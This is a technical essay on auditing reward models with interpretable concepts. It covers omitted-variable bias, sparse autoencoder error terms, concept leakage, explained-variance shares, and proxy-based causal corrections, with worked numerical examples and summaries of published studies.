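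An auditor of a reward model can avoid the problem by using linear regression to predict the difference between two responses' scores, instead of logistic regression to predict the choice. In the example, formatting raises the average lead from 0 to 1 point, so a linear regression gives the correct weight without knowing about the driver. Linear regression also avoids a problem that logistic regression would have even if it included every driver. Because a reward model always picks the response with the higher score, the logistic regression would predict its picks perfectly, and the weights would grow without limit. Correlated drivers still bias the linear regression, which would give formatting a weight of +0.3 in the first constructed example.

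Human votes come without scores, so analysts of chatbot rankings have to use logistic regression, and the regression weights change a lot as they add features. *Does style matter?* (LMSYS, 2024) presents a Chatbot Arena regression by Li and colleagues. Lists had a weight of 0.111 when the other features were headers and bold text, but 0.031 once the regression also included length. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) found the same pattern in about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website similar to Chatbot Arena. An increase of one standard deviation in lists went with 16.8% higher odds of winning when lists were the only formatting feature in the regression, and 6.6% higher odds when it included four others. When the regression also included length and measures of language, in a slightly smaller sample, the increase in odds was 1.7%, which was not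 statistically distinguishable from zero.

This shrinkage probably comes from the overlap between lists and the added features, which had a positive effect and a positive slope. Noncollapsibility can't explain it, because including an uncorrelated driver moves a logistic weight away from zero. Bold text kept more of its association, which fell from 27.0% alone to 19.0% with the other formatting features and 11.0% in the full regression. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading either the separate or the joint formatting figures as a feature's own contribution. This applies to the smallest figure too, since including unmeasured features could change it again.

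### From a missing concept to a misleading weight

It is tempting to argue that an important concept is missing from an explanation, so the reported weights mislead. The formula shows that this argument needs four premises:

1. Some unnamed driver changes the reward when all the named concepts stay the same.
2. In the audited responses, this driver rises or falls with the concept in question, even after accounting for the other named concepts.
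3. The resulting bias is large enough to change the conclusion.
4. Somebody interprets the weight as the effect of changing the concept alone.

Omitting an important concept biases the weight on a named concept only if the two are correlated. Suppose correctness affects the reward five times as much as any concept in the vocabulary, but correct and incorrect answers contain equal amounts of formatting. Omitting correctness then lowers the R² without biasing the weight on formatting. A much weaker driver, with an effect of 0.5, would add 0.4 to that weight if it increased by 0.8 on average with each unit of formatting.

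Egami, Fong and colleagues (2018), in *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts*, state the corresponding assumption for experiments in which people read texts. Unmeasured parts of a text that affect readers must be uncorrelated with the parts the researcher measures. In their example, a study tests how mentioning military service in a candidate's biography affects the candidate's rating. The assumption fails if some of the biographies add that the candidate was dishonourably discharged. The discharge presumably lowers the rating and appears only alongside military service, so by the sign rule the study would make service look less attractive than it is.

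An omitted driver can be closely connected to a named concept without biasing the concept's weight. Chernozhukov and colleagues give a mathematical example that also works for text. Suppose tone varies evenly from very cold to very warm, the reward rises steadily with warmth, and answers at both extremes use heavy formatting while neutral answers use little. Tone then completely determines the amount of formatting. But heavily formatted answers are cold as often as they are warm, so average tone does not change with formatting, and omitting tone does not bias the weight on formatting.

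An auditor cannot directly check the second premise for a driver that nobody has measured, but the premise is often plausible because features of writing tend to occur together, as the French votes illustrate. For the third premise, an auditor can assume how strong the missing driver is and calculate the largest bias it could cause.

A defender of the explanation may reject the fourth premise on the grounds that regression weights only describe associations. This is correct, and it is enough for some purposes. In the constructed example, the weight of +0.3 correctly predicts that, in new responses from the same source, one more standard deviation of formatting goes with 0.3 more reward on average. It also correctly predicts that best-of-n will favour formatted responses from this source, because responses with a reward one standard deviation above average have 0.35 standard deviations more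 formatting than average.

The reply fails once somebody uses the weight to decide what to change. A writer who adds headings to raise the score will lower it. A developer who wants to remove the apparent bonus might subtract 0.3M from the reward, which produces

r = −0.6M + 1.0U

The developer has doubled the penalty on formatting. The same audit would now give formatting a weight of exactly zero, so the correction would appear to have worked.

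### Natural and isolated effects

The two numbers in the constructed example, +0.3 and −0.3, can each be called the effect of formatting. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, distinguish between them. The natural effect of a concept, a term from *Text-Transport* (2023), includes everything that usually accompanies it. The isolated effect is that of the concept alone, averaged over the same distribution of everything else in the text. If r(1, z) is the reward of a text that has the concept and r(0, z) that of a text without it, where z stands for the rest of the text, then

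natural effect = average of r(1, z) over texts with the concept − average of r(0, z) over texts without it

isolated effect = average of r(1, z) − r(0, z) over one fixed distribution of z

Lin and colleagues give the example of humour in film scripts. Funny scripts also tend to be more cheerful and optimistic, so comparing audiences' reactions to funny and serious scripts measures the natural effect of humour, which includes the effect of optimism.

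To test whether isolated effects could be recovered, one study generated artificial counts of "helpful" votes for Amazon reviews from ten categories of words, so that each category's true effect was known. It then estimated the effect of one category while controlling for between two and nine of the others. The estimates came closer to the truth as the study controlled for more categories.

Which effect matters depends on the planned change. A developer who replaces unformatted answers with existing formatted ones from the same source will get the natural effect. A program that inserts headings into finished answers will produce something close to the isolated effect. Instructing a chatbot to use more formatting may produce neither. If the instruction raises M by one standard deviation and U by k, the reward in the constructed example changes by −0.3 + k, so it rises only if k is above 0.3.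 No regression on existing responses can show how the chatbot will react to the instruction.

The isolated effect of some concepts is also hard to define. The same answer is easy to imagine with and without bold text, but it is less clear what it would mean to make an answer more thorough without changing its length or content.

### An explainer built for missing concepts

The Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer (MCCE; Gao and Chen, 2024) estimates the effects of concepts when some concepts are missing. It takes a model's final internal state, which should contain information about the missing concepts, and removes everything that the named concepts can predict linearly. The remainder forms unnamed pseudo-concepts that are uncorrelated with the named concepts. A linear regression then predicts the model's output from the named concepts and the pseudo-concepts together.

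The method assumes that a weighted sum of the complete list of concepts would reproduce the model's output exactly. Gao and Chen consider this approximately true in many cases. The assumption would be false for a reward model that prefers concise summaries but long stories, unless the list contained a separate concept for each combination of length and text type.

Gao and Chen tested MCCE on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that people had edited to change one concept at a time (food, service, noise or ambiance), for instance by turning praise of the food into criticism. They hid one or two of the four concepts and measured the distance between the estimated and actual change in a model's output after each edit. With two concepts hidden, MCCE's error was 1.02 for the language model BERT and 0.82 for Llama 3, compared with 1.29 and 0.95 for an ordinary regression on the remaining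 concepts. Another method, the Causal Proxy Model, did about equally well, with errors of 1.01 and 0.81, but had to learn from human-edited examples.

These results seem to show that MCCE corrects the bias in the weights, but the omitted variable formula implies otherwise. The pseudo-concepts are uncorrelated with the named concepts, so their slope on each named concept is zero. Adding them to a least-squares regression leaves the weights on the named concepts unchanged. In the constructed example, the ideal pseudo-concept is U − 0.6M, the part of U that formatting cannot predict, and the regression becomes

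r = 0.3M + 1.0(U − 0.6M)

This equation is exactly right, and the R² rises from 0.123 to 1. The weight on formatting is still +0.3.

The smaller errors probably have another source. To estimate the effect of an edit, both MCCE and the ordinary regression predict the output for the edited review and subtract the model's actual output for the original. With the ordinary regression, this difference includes everything about the original review that the named concepts fail to explain. MCCE's pseudo-concepts account for much of that, so the estimate improves even if the weights do not.

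CEBaB was also the only dataset in the test. Benchmarks have since become more varied. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of texts from an explicit causal model, so that changing one concept also changed whatever depended on it. They tested many explanation methods on five models and found much room for improvement.

Other designs also let predictions use information outside the list of named concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested three of them on images of robots, with the robots' foot shape left out of the list. Even when the researchers corrected every listed concept, none of the designs was more accurate than an ordinary neural network. One had encoded foot shape internally but made little use of it.

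To correct the weight on a named concept, an analyst needs a variable that captures the missing driver's overlap with that concept, but MCCE removes this overlap.

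## How much of the reward named concepts account for

An explanation can fit every score exactly and still give formatting a weight with the wrong sign, as MCCE does in the constructed example. A good fit doesn't show that the weights are right, but it limits how much of the reward can come from drivers outside the vocabulary, at least among the responses in the audit.

### Variance between and within groups

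Suppose an auditor sorts responses into groups, so that all the responses in a group have the same score on every concept in the vocabulary. The variance of the reward then splits exactly:

variance of reward = variance of the group averages + average variance within groups

Larger groups count for more in both terms. The share of the reward that the vocabulary accounts for is the variance of the group averages divided by the total variance. No formula that uses only these concepts, however complicated, can reach a higher R² on those responses. If the vocabulary is sufficient, the share is 100%.

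In the constructed example, formatting M accounts for 12% of the variance in reward if M and the unnamed driver U follow normal distributions. The other 88% is variance within groups, which comes from the part of U that formatting cannot predict.

The share depends on the audit distribution as much as on the reward model. If the correlation between M and U were 0.9 instead of 0.6, formatting would account for 65% of the reward, and its short weight would be +0.6. The explanation would look much more complete, but its weight would be further from the correct −0.3.

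An auditor should also subtract each prompt's average from the rewards and concept scores before calculating the share of the reward that the concepts account for. Otherwise the share could be high just because the concepts distinguish legal questions from cooking questions, whose rewards are not comparable.

A reward model is a fixed function, so the variance within groups contains no random noise, and a perfect vocabulary of concepts would explain all the variance in reward. Human ratings do contain noise, so nobody knows how much of their variance such a vocabulary would explain.

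### What the unexplained part contains

A linear regression usually explains less of the reward than the named concepts could, because it misses interactions such as a bonus for headings only in long answers. An auditor can measure the difference by fitting a more flexible model, such as a large collection of decision trees, to the same concept scores and testing both models on new responses. If the regression explains 45% of the variance in reward and the flexible model explains 60%, at least 15 percentage points come from the way the named concepts combine.

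The flexible model is needed because groups in real data are usually too small. Twenty concepts scored from 1 to 5 have about 95 trillion possible combinations, so hardly any two responses will match on all of them. When some do match, averaging half the squared difference in reward over the matched pairs estimates the variance within groups. The two answers that scored 2.4 and 1.9 in the earlier example would contribute 0.125 to this average.

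Measurement error also makes the vocabulary look less complete than it is. Suppose politeness accounts for 50% of the reward, but two independent scorings of politeness correlate at only 0.8. A regression on one scoring would explain 40%. Averaging the two would raise this to about 44%, and averaging more would bring it closer to 50%. If the share rises this way, part of the residual comes from random measurement error. Repeated scoring by the same judge does not reveal a consistent error, such as a habit of rating long answers as more polite, but scoring by a different judge might.

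Any variation in reward still unexplained after these checks probably comes from unnamed drivers, including those that change the effect of a named concept, such as an unlisted type of task that determines whether conciseness helps. A more direct check is to rewrite a response while keeping its concept scores fixed and see whether the reward changes.

### Predicting people's choices from 32 features

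Movva and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to measure what interpretable features account for in preference data. Their method, WIMHF, turns each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that summarises its meaning. It subtracts one embedding from the other and trains an SAE to describe the difference with 32 features, of which four are active in an average pair. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and names the feature. A second language model then uses only the name to judge which response in each of 300 other pairs has more of the feature. WIMHF keeps the name if these judgments correlate significantly with the feature's actual values. A logistic regression then estimates how each feature relates to people's choices, controlling for response length.

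Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets:

- votes from Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena;
- Community Alignment and PRISM, in which people discussed their values with chatbots;
- HH-RLHF, a collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness;
- Reddit comments, compared by their upvotes;
- PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset;
- the mixture of preference data used for the Tulu 3 language model.

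They removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those about mathematics and coding, because correctness may be the main factor in those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

To test how much the features capture, they predicted choices from all the features together and compared the result with a reward model they trained from Llama-3.2-3B on the same data. They measured accuracy by AUC, which is the probability that the predictions favour response A more strongly in a random pair where people chose A than in a random pair where people chose B. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

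| Dataset | 32 features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

On average over these five datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance and 84% of the improvement that the full embeddings allow. They did almost as well as the reward model on LMArena but much worse on HH-RLHF.

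Most of the shortfall on HH-RLHF is already present in the embeddings, before the SAE is applied. The full embeddings trail the reward model by 0.142, and the features trail it by 0.202. The embeddings represent only the responses, and adding terms for how prompt and response interact raised their AUC from 0.647 to 0.674. Movva and colleagues suggest that whether a response is correct for its specific prompt may explain part of the remaining gap.

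The 67% figure comes from predictions that use the features' numerical values, which the names describe only loosely. The average correlation between a feature and the judgments based on its name was 0.33, and on average only about 20 of the 32 names passed the significance test. Predictions from the names alone would probably be worse, so 67% is not a reliable estimate of the share of preferences that people can now name.

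AUC also makes the features look closer to the reward model than explained variance does. If the predictions follow normal distributions with the same spread for both outcomes, the features' AUC of 0.672 corresponds to explaining about 9% of the variance in choices, and the reward model's 0.766 corresponds to about 21%. By that measure, the features explain 43% as much variance as the reward model.

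Increasing the SAE from 32 features to as many as 128 didn't improve the average AUC, although on Community Alignment it raised the number of distinct features with reliable names from 24 to 72. A longer list of concepts is therefore not necessarily more complete.

Another method, Inverse Constitutional AI, asks a language model to propose principles that explain people's choices. Movva and colleagues put the ten strongest features and the ten strongest principles from each of five datasets into joint regressions. Of the 50 principles, 21 still predicted choices significantly, so the ten strongest features had missed something that another method could put into words.

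More importantly, all these figures measure how well named concepts predict human choices, whereas an auditor wants to know how much of the variation in the reward model's own scores they explain. Suppose a reward is the sum of two uncorrelated parts with equal variance. One part consists of named concepts and predicts what people choose, and the other is a quirk that people don't care about. The named concepts would then predict human choices better than the reward model itself, so they would achieve more than 100% of its gain. Yet they would account for only half of the variance in its scores, and the other half would come from the kind of driver an auditor is looking for. Measuring the share that named concepts account for requires regressing the reward model's score differences on the features.

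### Splitting the reward inside the model

An auditor with access to a reward model's internal state can avoid part of this problem. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final internal state h, plus a constant. If an SAE describes that state, then

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b + e

where each f is the strength of a feature, each d is the direction in which that feature moves the state, b is a constant, and e is the error, meaning whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Multiplying everything by the reward head's weights w gives

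r = f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + … + w·e + constant

Nadaf's version of this formula is approximate because it leaves out the error term. Including that term makes the formula exact for every response. An auditor can also add up the contributions of features with good descriptions separately from those without, which splits each reward into a described part, an undescribed part, the SAE error and a constant. The SAE has to be applied to the state that the reward head reads, because earlier states still pass through nonlinear layers.

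Even when each response's reward splits exactly into a described part and an error, w·e, the share of variance due to each part is not always unique. Suppose the described part has a variance of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the correlation between them is −0.5. The reward then has a variance of 0.75. A regression of the reward on the described part gives an R² of 75%. Another common method credits each part with its covariance with the reward, which gives 100% to the described part and nothing to the error, even though removing the error would change almost every score. It is safer to report the variance of w·e, along with its largest values.

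w·e can be large even when the SAE's overall error is low. Training an SAE minimises the error over thousands of directions, but the reward depends on only one of them. If that direction contains less than 5% of the variance in the internal state, an SAE that reproduces 95% of the variance could in principle capture none of the variation in reward.

Nadaf has not measured how much of the reward variance SAE features account for, and lists this as the next high-priority experiment. Zhang and colleagues calculate the reward directly from the features, with no error term, so the features account for 100% of the reward by construction. Their results suggest that using interpretable features need not make a reward model less accurate. Their 4.3-billion-parameter model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models prefer better responses, compared with 71.8 for Skywork-Llama-8B,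 a larger conventional model.

The 100% figure includes features without a description, and Zhang and colleagues don't report what share of the variance comes from the described ones. The descriptions can also be imprecise. GPT-4o labelled one feature "Ethical considerations", but the texts that activate it include the stock phrase "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." If the model rewards this phrase, a reader relying on the label would attribute the reward to ethics.

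Conventional SAEs don't fully reconstruct a model's internal state, and research suggests that the error won't disappear as they grow. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined SAEs for three language models, two from the Gemma 2 family and one from Llama 3.1. A linear formula applied to the internal state predicted about half of the error and 70 to 95% of the variation in its size, so the error was not purely random. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same words as smaller ones.

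The part of the error that the formula could not predict stayed roughly constant in the models' middle layers as the SAEs grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Engels and colleagues reduced the total error by choosing the active features in a better way, but this hardly affected the unpredicted part. SAEs from earlier components of the model explained some of the unpredicted part, but at most about 10% of the total error.

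Researchers disagreed at the time about how much the error affects the model's output. Engels and colleagues report that Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors harm predictions more than random changes of the same size. Two follow-up studies found that this difference disappears when the comparison uses more realistic changes, in the direction of the difference between two actual internal states. In Engels and colleagues' own tests, both parts of the error harmed predictions roughly in proportion to their size. These results concern language models, so they don't establish how large w·e is in a reward model, but they give an auditor good reason to expect that w·e varies systematically with the text.

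### Concept scores that contain too much

The share of the reward that named concepts account for can be underestimated if the auditor measures the concepts badly. It can also be overestimated, because a concept's score may contain information about something missing from the vocabulary, which researchers call leakage.

Nadaf compared the internal states of two reward models on contrasting texts to find directions for six concepts, including confidence and hedging. In one of the models, Skywork, moving the internal state along either of these two directions raised the reward, by 0.77 points per unit for confidence and 0.71 for hedging. Since one would expect confidence and hedging to have opposite effects, both directions probably contain something else that the model rewards.

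A named concept can also stand in for one that is missing from the vocabulary. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that responses emphasising environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 percentage points lower. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Dislike of the topic was probably not the reason, since 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. An explanation that included sustainability but not relevance would attribute this part of people's choices to sustainability.

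Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage even when the true values of the concepts were useless for the task. They studied concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts from an input and then use only those predictions to produce an answer. In one experiment, the model had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, and the only concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". The data contained no fours or fives, so the true value of both concepts was always "no". The model still got 69% of the answers right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. It used the predicted probabilities of the two concepts, which depend on how much each digit resembles a four or a five and so carry information about which digit it is.

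In another experiment, the correct answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were present, but the model had scores for only two of them. When only one of those two is present, the answer depends on the third, so even perfect knowledge of the two allows an AUC of only 0.875. The model reached 0.999 because Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept predictions and the final answer together, which led the two scores to encode the third concept as well. Adding an extra, unlabelled number to store the missing concept did not reliably prevent this.

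The same could happen in Zhang and colleagues' reward model. They froze the SAE while training on preferences but continued to train the layers that feed into it. Training could therefore have changed what activates each feature in ways that help predict the reward. GPT-4o described the features after this training, so its descriptions can reflect such changes, but only those visible in the examples it read.

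Leakage can also greatly inflate the share of the reward that a named concept accounts for in an ordinary regression. In the constructed example, suppose the judge scoring formatting is partly influenced by the unnamed care in the writing, so that its score is M + 0.5U instead of M. The share that "formatting" accounts for then rises from 12% to 37%, and its weight per standard deviation rises from 0.3 to 0.52, even though adding formatting still lowers the reward by 0.3.

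*Measuring What Matters* tests for leakage by rounding each of a model's concept probabilities to "yes" or "no", which does not change which concepts the model predicts are present. For models trained on automatically chosen or labelled concepts, rounding lowered accuracy by about as much as replacing the probabilities with the correct labels. For concepts labelled by an image model, for example, using the correct labels lowered a standard bottleneck model's accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. These models had relied on information in the exact probabilities that did not belong to the concepts.

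An auditor could round the concept scores and check whether they then account for less of the reward. But for a concept like politeness, rounding also discards real differences of degree, so improving the measurements is a clearer test. If the errors are random, better scores for the same concepts should account for more of the reward. If they account for less, the old scores probably contained something that doesn't belong to the named concepts.

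*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) studies what happens when people correct the concepts in a model whose concept set is incomplete, meaning that some uncertainty about the answer remains once all the concepts are known. For a deterministic reward, this means that the reward varies within groups of inputs that share the same concept values. The models in the study had five named concepts and an additional channel for everything else, while the answer also depended on 2 to 15 unlisted concepts.

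Correcting wrong concepts can make the prediction worse. Without special training, 84% of the possible orders of correction led at some point to a worse prediction than no correction. Full correction also did more harm when the unlisted concepts mattered more. The same pattern appeared with 80 different lists of 50 concepts for identifying bird species in photographs. When the model was trained to do well after full correction, 91% of the sampled orders still passed through a harmful stage. Adding a penalty for each harmful step lowered this to 51%. Verghese and colleagues suggest that the models learn to combine particular errors in the concept scores with information in the additional channel, so correcting only the concept scores breaks the combination.

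Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, deal with this by updating the additional channel too. Their model learns how the named concepts and the unnamed remainder vary together, and when somebody corrects a concept, it adjusts the remainder to match. They report that it predicts better than competing designs on incomplete concept sets, such as one cut from 112 bird concepts to 22, and that corrections remain effective.

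In the constructed example, correcting the formatting score upward would also raise the model's estimate of U. For an auditor, this adjustment is right if the original score was a mistake, because more formatting is a sign of more U, but wrong if somebody has added formatting to the response, which leaves U unchanged.

### Why a high average proves little

A vocabulary can account for 97.5% of the variance in reward and still omit a very strong driver, even if it has no leakage and measures every concept perfectly. Variance is an average over responses, so such a driver can contribute little to it if it is rare.

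For example, let an unnamed driver occur in 1 of every 1,000 responses and raise the reward by 5 standard deviations. It adds

0.001 × 0.999 × 5² ≈ 0.025

to a variance of 1, or about 2.5%. A driver that occurs in half of all responses and raises the reward by only 0.32 standard deviations would add the same amount. The accounted share can't tell these two drivers apart, although the rare one could lift an average response above nearly all others, and best-of-n or training could then make such responses far more common than they were in the audit.

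A random sample of 1,000 responses has a 37% chance of missing a driver that affects one response in 1,000. The named concepts would then appear to account for 100% of the reward. An auditor should therefore check the largest residuals as well as the average, and calculate the share of reward explained separately for different languages, topics and types of task.

Average accuracy can hide lower accuracy on unfamiliar cases. *Measuring What Matters* trained models on robots with six types of foot and tested them on ten types. With every listed concept corrected, the standard bottleneck model classified about 86% of the robots correctly, but its accuracy was 92% for robots with familiar feet and only 77% for those with new ones. Every listed foot concept was false for the new types, so the list could not express the difference that mattered.

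A small number of examples can also have a large effect on what a reward model learns. On LMArena, Movva and colleagues found a feature for pairs in which one response refused a harmful request and the other complied. People mostly chose the response that complied. The researchers reversed the choice in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. Their dataset was drawn from two releases with roughly 240,000 votes in total. A reward model trained on the edited data scored 46.2% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, up from 8.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its scores on other questions stayed about the same. The large effect of these few pairs on safety would be hard to detect from a general measure of how well the features predict choices.

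### When a large residual is harmless

A vocabulary can also leave most of the reward unexplained when nothing is wrong with the reward model. Suppose an auditor lists only style features, half of the answers are correct, and the reward model gives correct answers 4 extra points. Correctness then contributes a variance of 4. If style contributes a variance of 1 and is unrelated to correctness, the vocabulary accounts for only 20% of the variance in reward. The other 80% comes from the model rewarding correctness, as its developers want.

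For questions with known answers, an auditor can check whether a low explained share is a concern by adding correctness to the vocabulary of concepts. If the unexplained part nearly disappears, it isn't. Open-ended questions are harder to check because they have no answer key. A large unexplained part might mean that the reward model favors sound reasoning or that it favors a particular language model's style, and an auditor can't tell which from its size alone.

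## Controlling for an unnamed driver through proxies

An auditor who can't measure a driver may still be able to measure a proxy, which is something related to it. The textbook example comes from labour economics. People with more schooling earn more, but they may also be more able, and ability could raise their earnings whatever their schooling. Surveys don't record ability, but some include an IQ score that can serve as a proxy for it.

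### Test scores and ability

Griliches (1977) analysed a survey of 3,025 young American men in *Estimating the Returns to Schooling*. The outcome was the logarithm of typical earnings in the occupation each man expected to have at 30. Without a test score in the regression, a year of schooling had a weight of 0.068, which corresponds to roughly 7% higher earnings. Adding the IQ score lowered the weight to 0.059.

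About 30% of the variance of the IQ scores appeared to be error. To allow for this, Griliches replaced each score with one predicted from a second test and the man's family background. The weight on schooling fell further, to 0.052. Controlling for the original IQ scores had therefore removed 0.009 of a total bias of 0.016, a little over half.

Even the corrected figure depends on IQ being the right thing to measure. Griliches considered the possibility that the "ability" behind higher earnings has little to do with IQ and could just as well be energy or motivation. This is a bigger problem for an unnamed driver, because nobody knows what a proxy for it should measure.

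Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, show how a noisy control can support an absurd conclusion. They simulated 120 summer days on which heat raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature lowered it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which were mostly noise, lowered it only to 0.33.

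Larger samples make such false findings more likely, because they make even a small leftover correlation statistically significant. One of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases has modest correlations and 30,000 observations, and an auditor can easily score that many responses. When the measurements were 60% noise, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gave them 76% of the time. When the measurements were 20% noise, the rate was still 25%.

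### A noisy proxy in the constructed example

In the constructed example, the short regression gives formatting M a weight of +0.3 instead of the correct −0.3. Suppose the auditor finds a proxy for the unnamed driver U:

P = U + noise

where the noise has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to everything else. Half of the variance of P comes from U, so its reliability is 0.5. Regressing the reward on M and P gives

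r = 0.066M + 0.390P + remainder

The weight on formatting has fallen from 0.30 to 0.066, but it still has the wrong sign. When two responses have the same P, the one with more formatting still tends to have more U, by 0.366 per unit of M. Adding this to the correct weight of −0.3 gives 0.066.

The result depends on the proxy's reliability:

| Reliability of P | Weight on formatting |
|---|---|
| 0 | +0.30 |
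| 0.5 | +0.07 |
| 0.61 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.13 |
| 0.9 | −0.21 |
| 1 | −0.30 |

The sign is correct only if the reliability of P exceeds about 0.61. That threshold is specific to this example, and an auditor who has never observed U can't calculate P's reliability.

Averaging several proxies helps if their noise is independent. Averaging two proxies like P would give a weight of −0.04, and averaging ten would give −0.22. *Causal Inference in Possibly Nonlinear Factor Models* (2020) shows that in a similar setting some bias remains with any finite number of proxies. Averaging also never removes noise that the proxies share.

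A reward model can acquire a weight in this way. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a reward model that receives a response's length and a noisy measure of its quality. Length has no effect on people's preferences in the simulation, but better responses are longer, so the model learns to reward length. An audit that reports a positive weight on length would then describe the model correctly, even though people don't prefer responses for being longer.

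### Identification from two groups of proxies

A single noisy proxy can remove all the bias if the auditor knows exactly how noisy it is, but auditors rarely do. Miao, Geng and Tchetgen Tchetgen proved that two proxies can be enough without this knowledge in *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016). The two proxies have different roles, and in the formatting example they are the formatting-side proxy Z and the reward-side proxy W.

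*An Introduction to Proximal Causal Learning* (Tchetgen Tchetgen, Ying and colleagues, 2020) illustrates both kinds of proxy with HIV treatment. Doctors used to consider a patient's CD4 immune cell count when deciding whether to start treatment. The count is a treatment-side proxy because it is a noisy measure of the immune system, which affects the disease, while the count itself probably doesn't. When the outcome is cognitive decline, a test of mental functioning can be an outcome-side proxy because it reflects an underlying impairment that influences both the decline and the patient's willingness to take the medicine.

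For a reward model, the method needs five conditions:

1. The unnamed drivers in U, together with the named concepts, include everything that confounds the effect of formatting.
2. Z has no effect on the reward once formatting and U are fixed.
3. W is unrelated to formatting once U is fixed.
4. Z and W are unrelated to each other once formatting and U are fixed.
5. Both proxies vary enough with U. If U has three categories, for example, each proxy needs at least three.

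Statisticians call the general form of the last condition "completeness". The auditor can define U broadly enough to satisfy the first condition, but a broader U requires richer proxies. The method also requires responses with and without formatting at every value of U.

Under these conditions, the auditor looks for a function h of formatting and W, called a bridge function, whose average matches the average reward in every group of responses with the same formatting and the same Z:

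average of r given M and Z = average of h(M, W) given M and Z

Everything in this equation can be estimated without observing U. If all responses had formatting level m, their average reward would then be the average of h(m, W) over all responses.

In the constructed example, let Z be U plus noise with a variance of 1, and let W be 0.5U plus independent noise. Two ordinary regressions are enough:

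r = 0.066M + 0.390Z + remainder

W = 0.183M + 0.195Z + remainder

Z is related to the reward and to W only through U, apart from its correlation with formatting. The ratio 0.390 / 0.195 = 2 therefore shows that a change in U that raises W by one point raises the reward by two. The auditor doubles W's weight on formatting and subtracts it from the reward's:

0.066 − 2 × 0.183 = −0.300

This is the correct effect, even though each of the two proxies is too noisy to give the right sign when used as an ordinary control. The bridge function is h = −0.3M + 2W. Griliches used the same arithmetic to correct for the error in IQ scores.

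*Many Proxy Controls* (Deaner, 2021) extends the linear method to large groups of proxies. It requires zero correlation instead of full independence, and each group must contain at least as many proxies as there are confounders. An auditor can then also work out the number of confounders from the data, because it equals the number of independent patterns in the weights that predict the W proxies from formatting and the Z proxies. This number doesn't include any driver that no proxy reflects. Deaner's model also assumes that formatting has the same effect on every response, which would be wrong for a reward model that rewards headings only in long answers.

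### When the conditions fail

The data can't confirm conditions 2 to 4, because they all involve the unobserved U. For this reason, *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns that the method is not a complete solution. Researchers have developed several partial remedies.

*Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) suggests assuming a minimum number of valid proxies, then checking whether the estimate stays the same under other minimums. *A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) instead assumes a strength for each forbidden connection and recalculates the effect.

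If the proxies don't vary enough with U, they may not identify a single effect, but they can still give a range. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (Ghassami, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) derives such bounds from a single proxy. Suppose formatting is either present or absent, and a formatting-side proxy Z divides the formatted responses into three groups with average rewards of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.1. The unformatted responses would then average between 1.2 and 2.1 if they were formatted. If they average 1.4 without formatting, adding it changes their average reward by between −0.2 and +0.7.

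The bound requires that some reweighting of the three groups would give the formatted responses the same mix of U as the unformatted ones. This condition is weaker than completeness, but it still excludes useless proxies. Such a proxy can produce the narrowest range. If Z is random, all three groups have the same average reward, and the range shrinks to the ordinary, confounded difference between formatted and unformatted responses.

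Ghassami and colleagues also derive bounds for two proxies that violate conditions 2 and 3. The proxies must still be independent of each other given formatting and U, which is hard to achieve with text.

### What could serve as a proxy for a reward model

Simple text features are the easiest candidates to measure. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers and other features because reward models may respond to them directly. A feature with a direct effect on the reward can't be Z. Length can't easily be W either, since headings and lists add length even when U stays the same.

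An embedding reflects a response's formatting as well as its content, so it is related to formatting even among responses with the same value of the unnamed driver U. The effect of formatting on the score also passes through the audited model's own hidden activations, so controlling for them can remove the effect being measured. A regression that controls for the model's final internal state fits every score exactly and gives formatting, like every other concept, a weight of zero.

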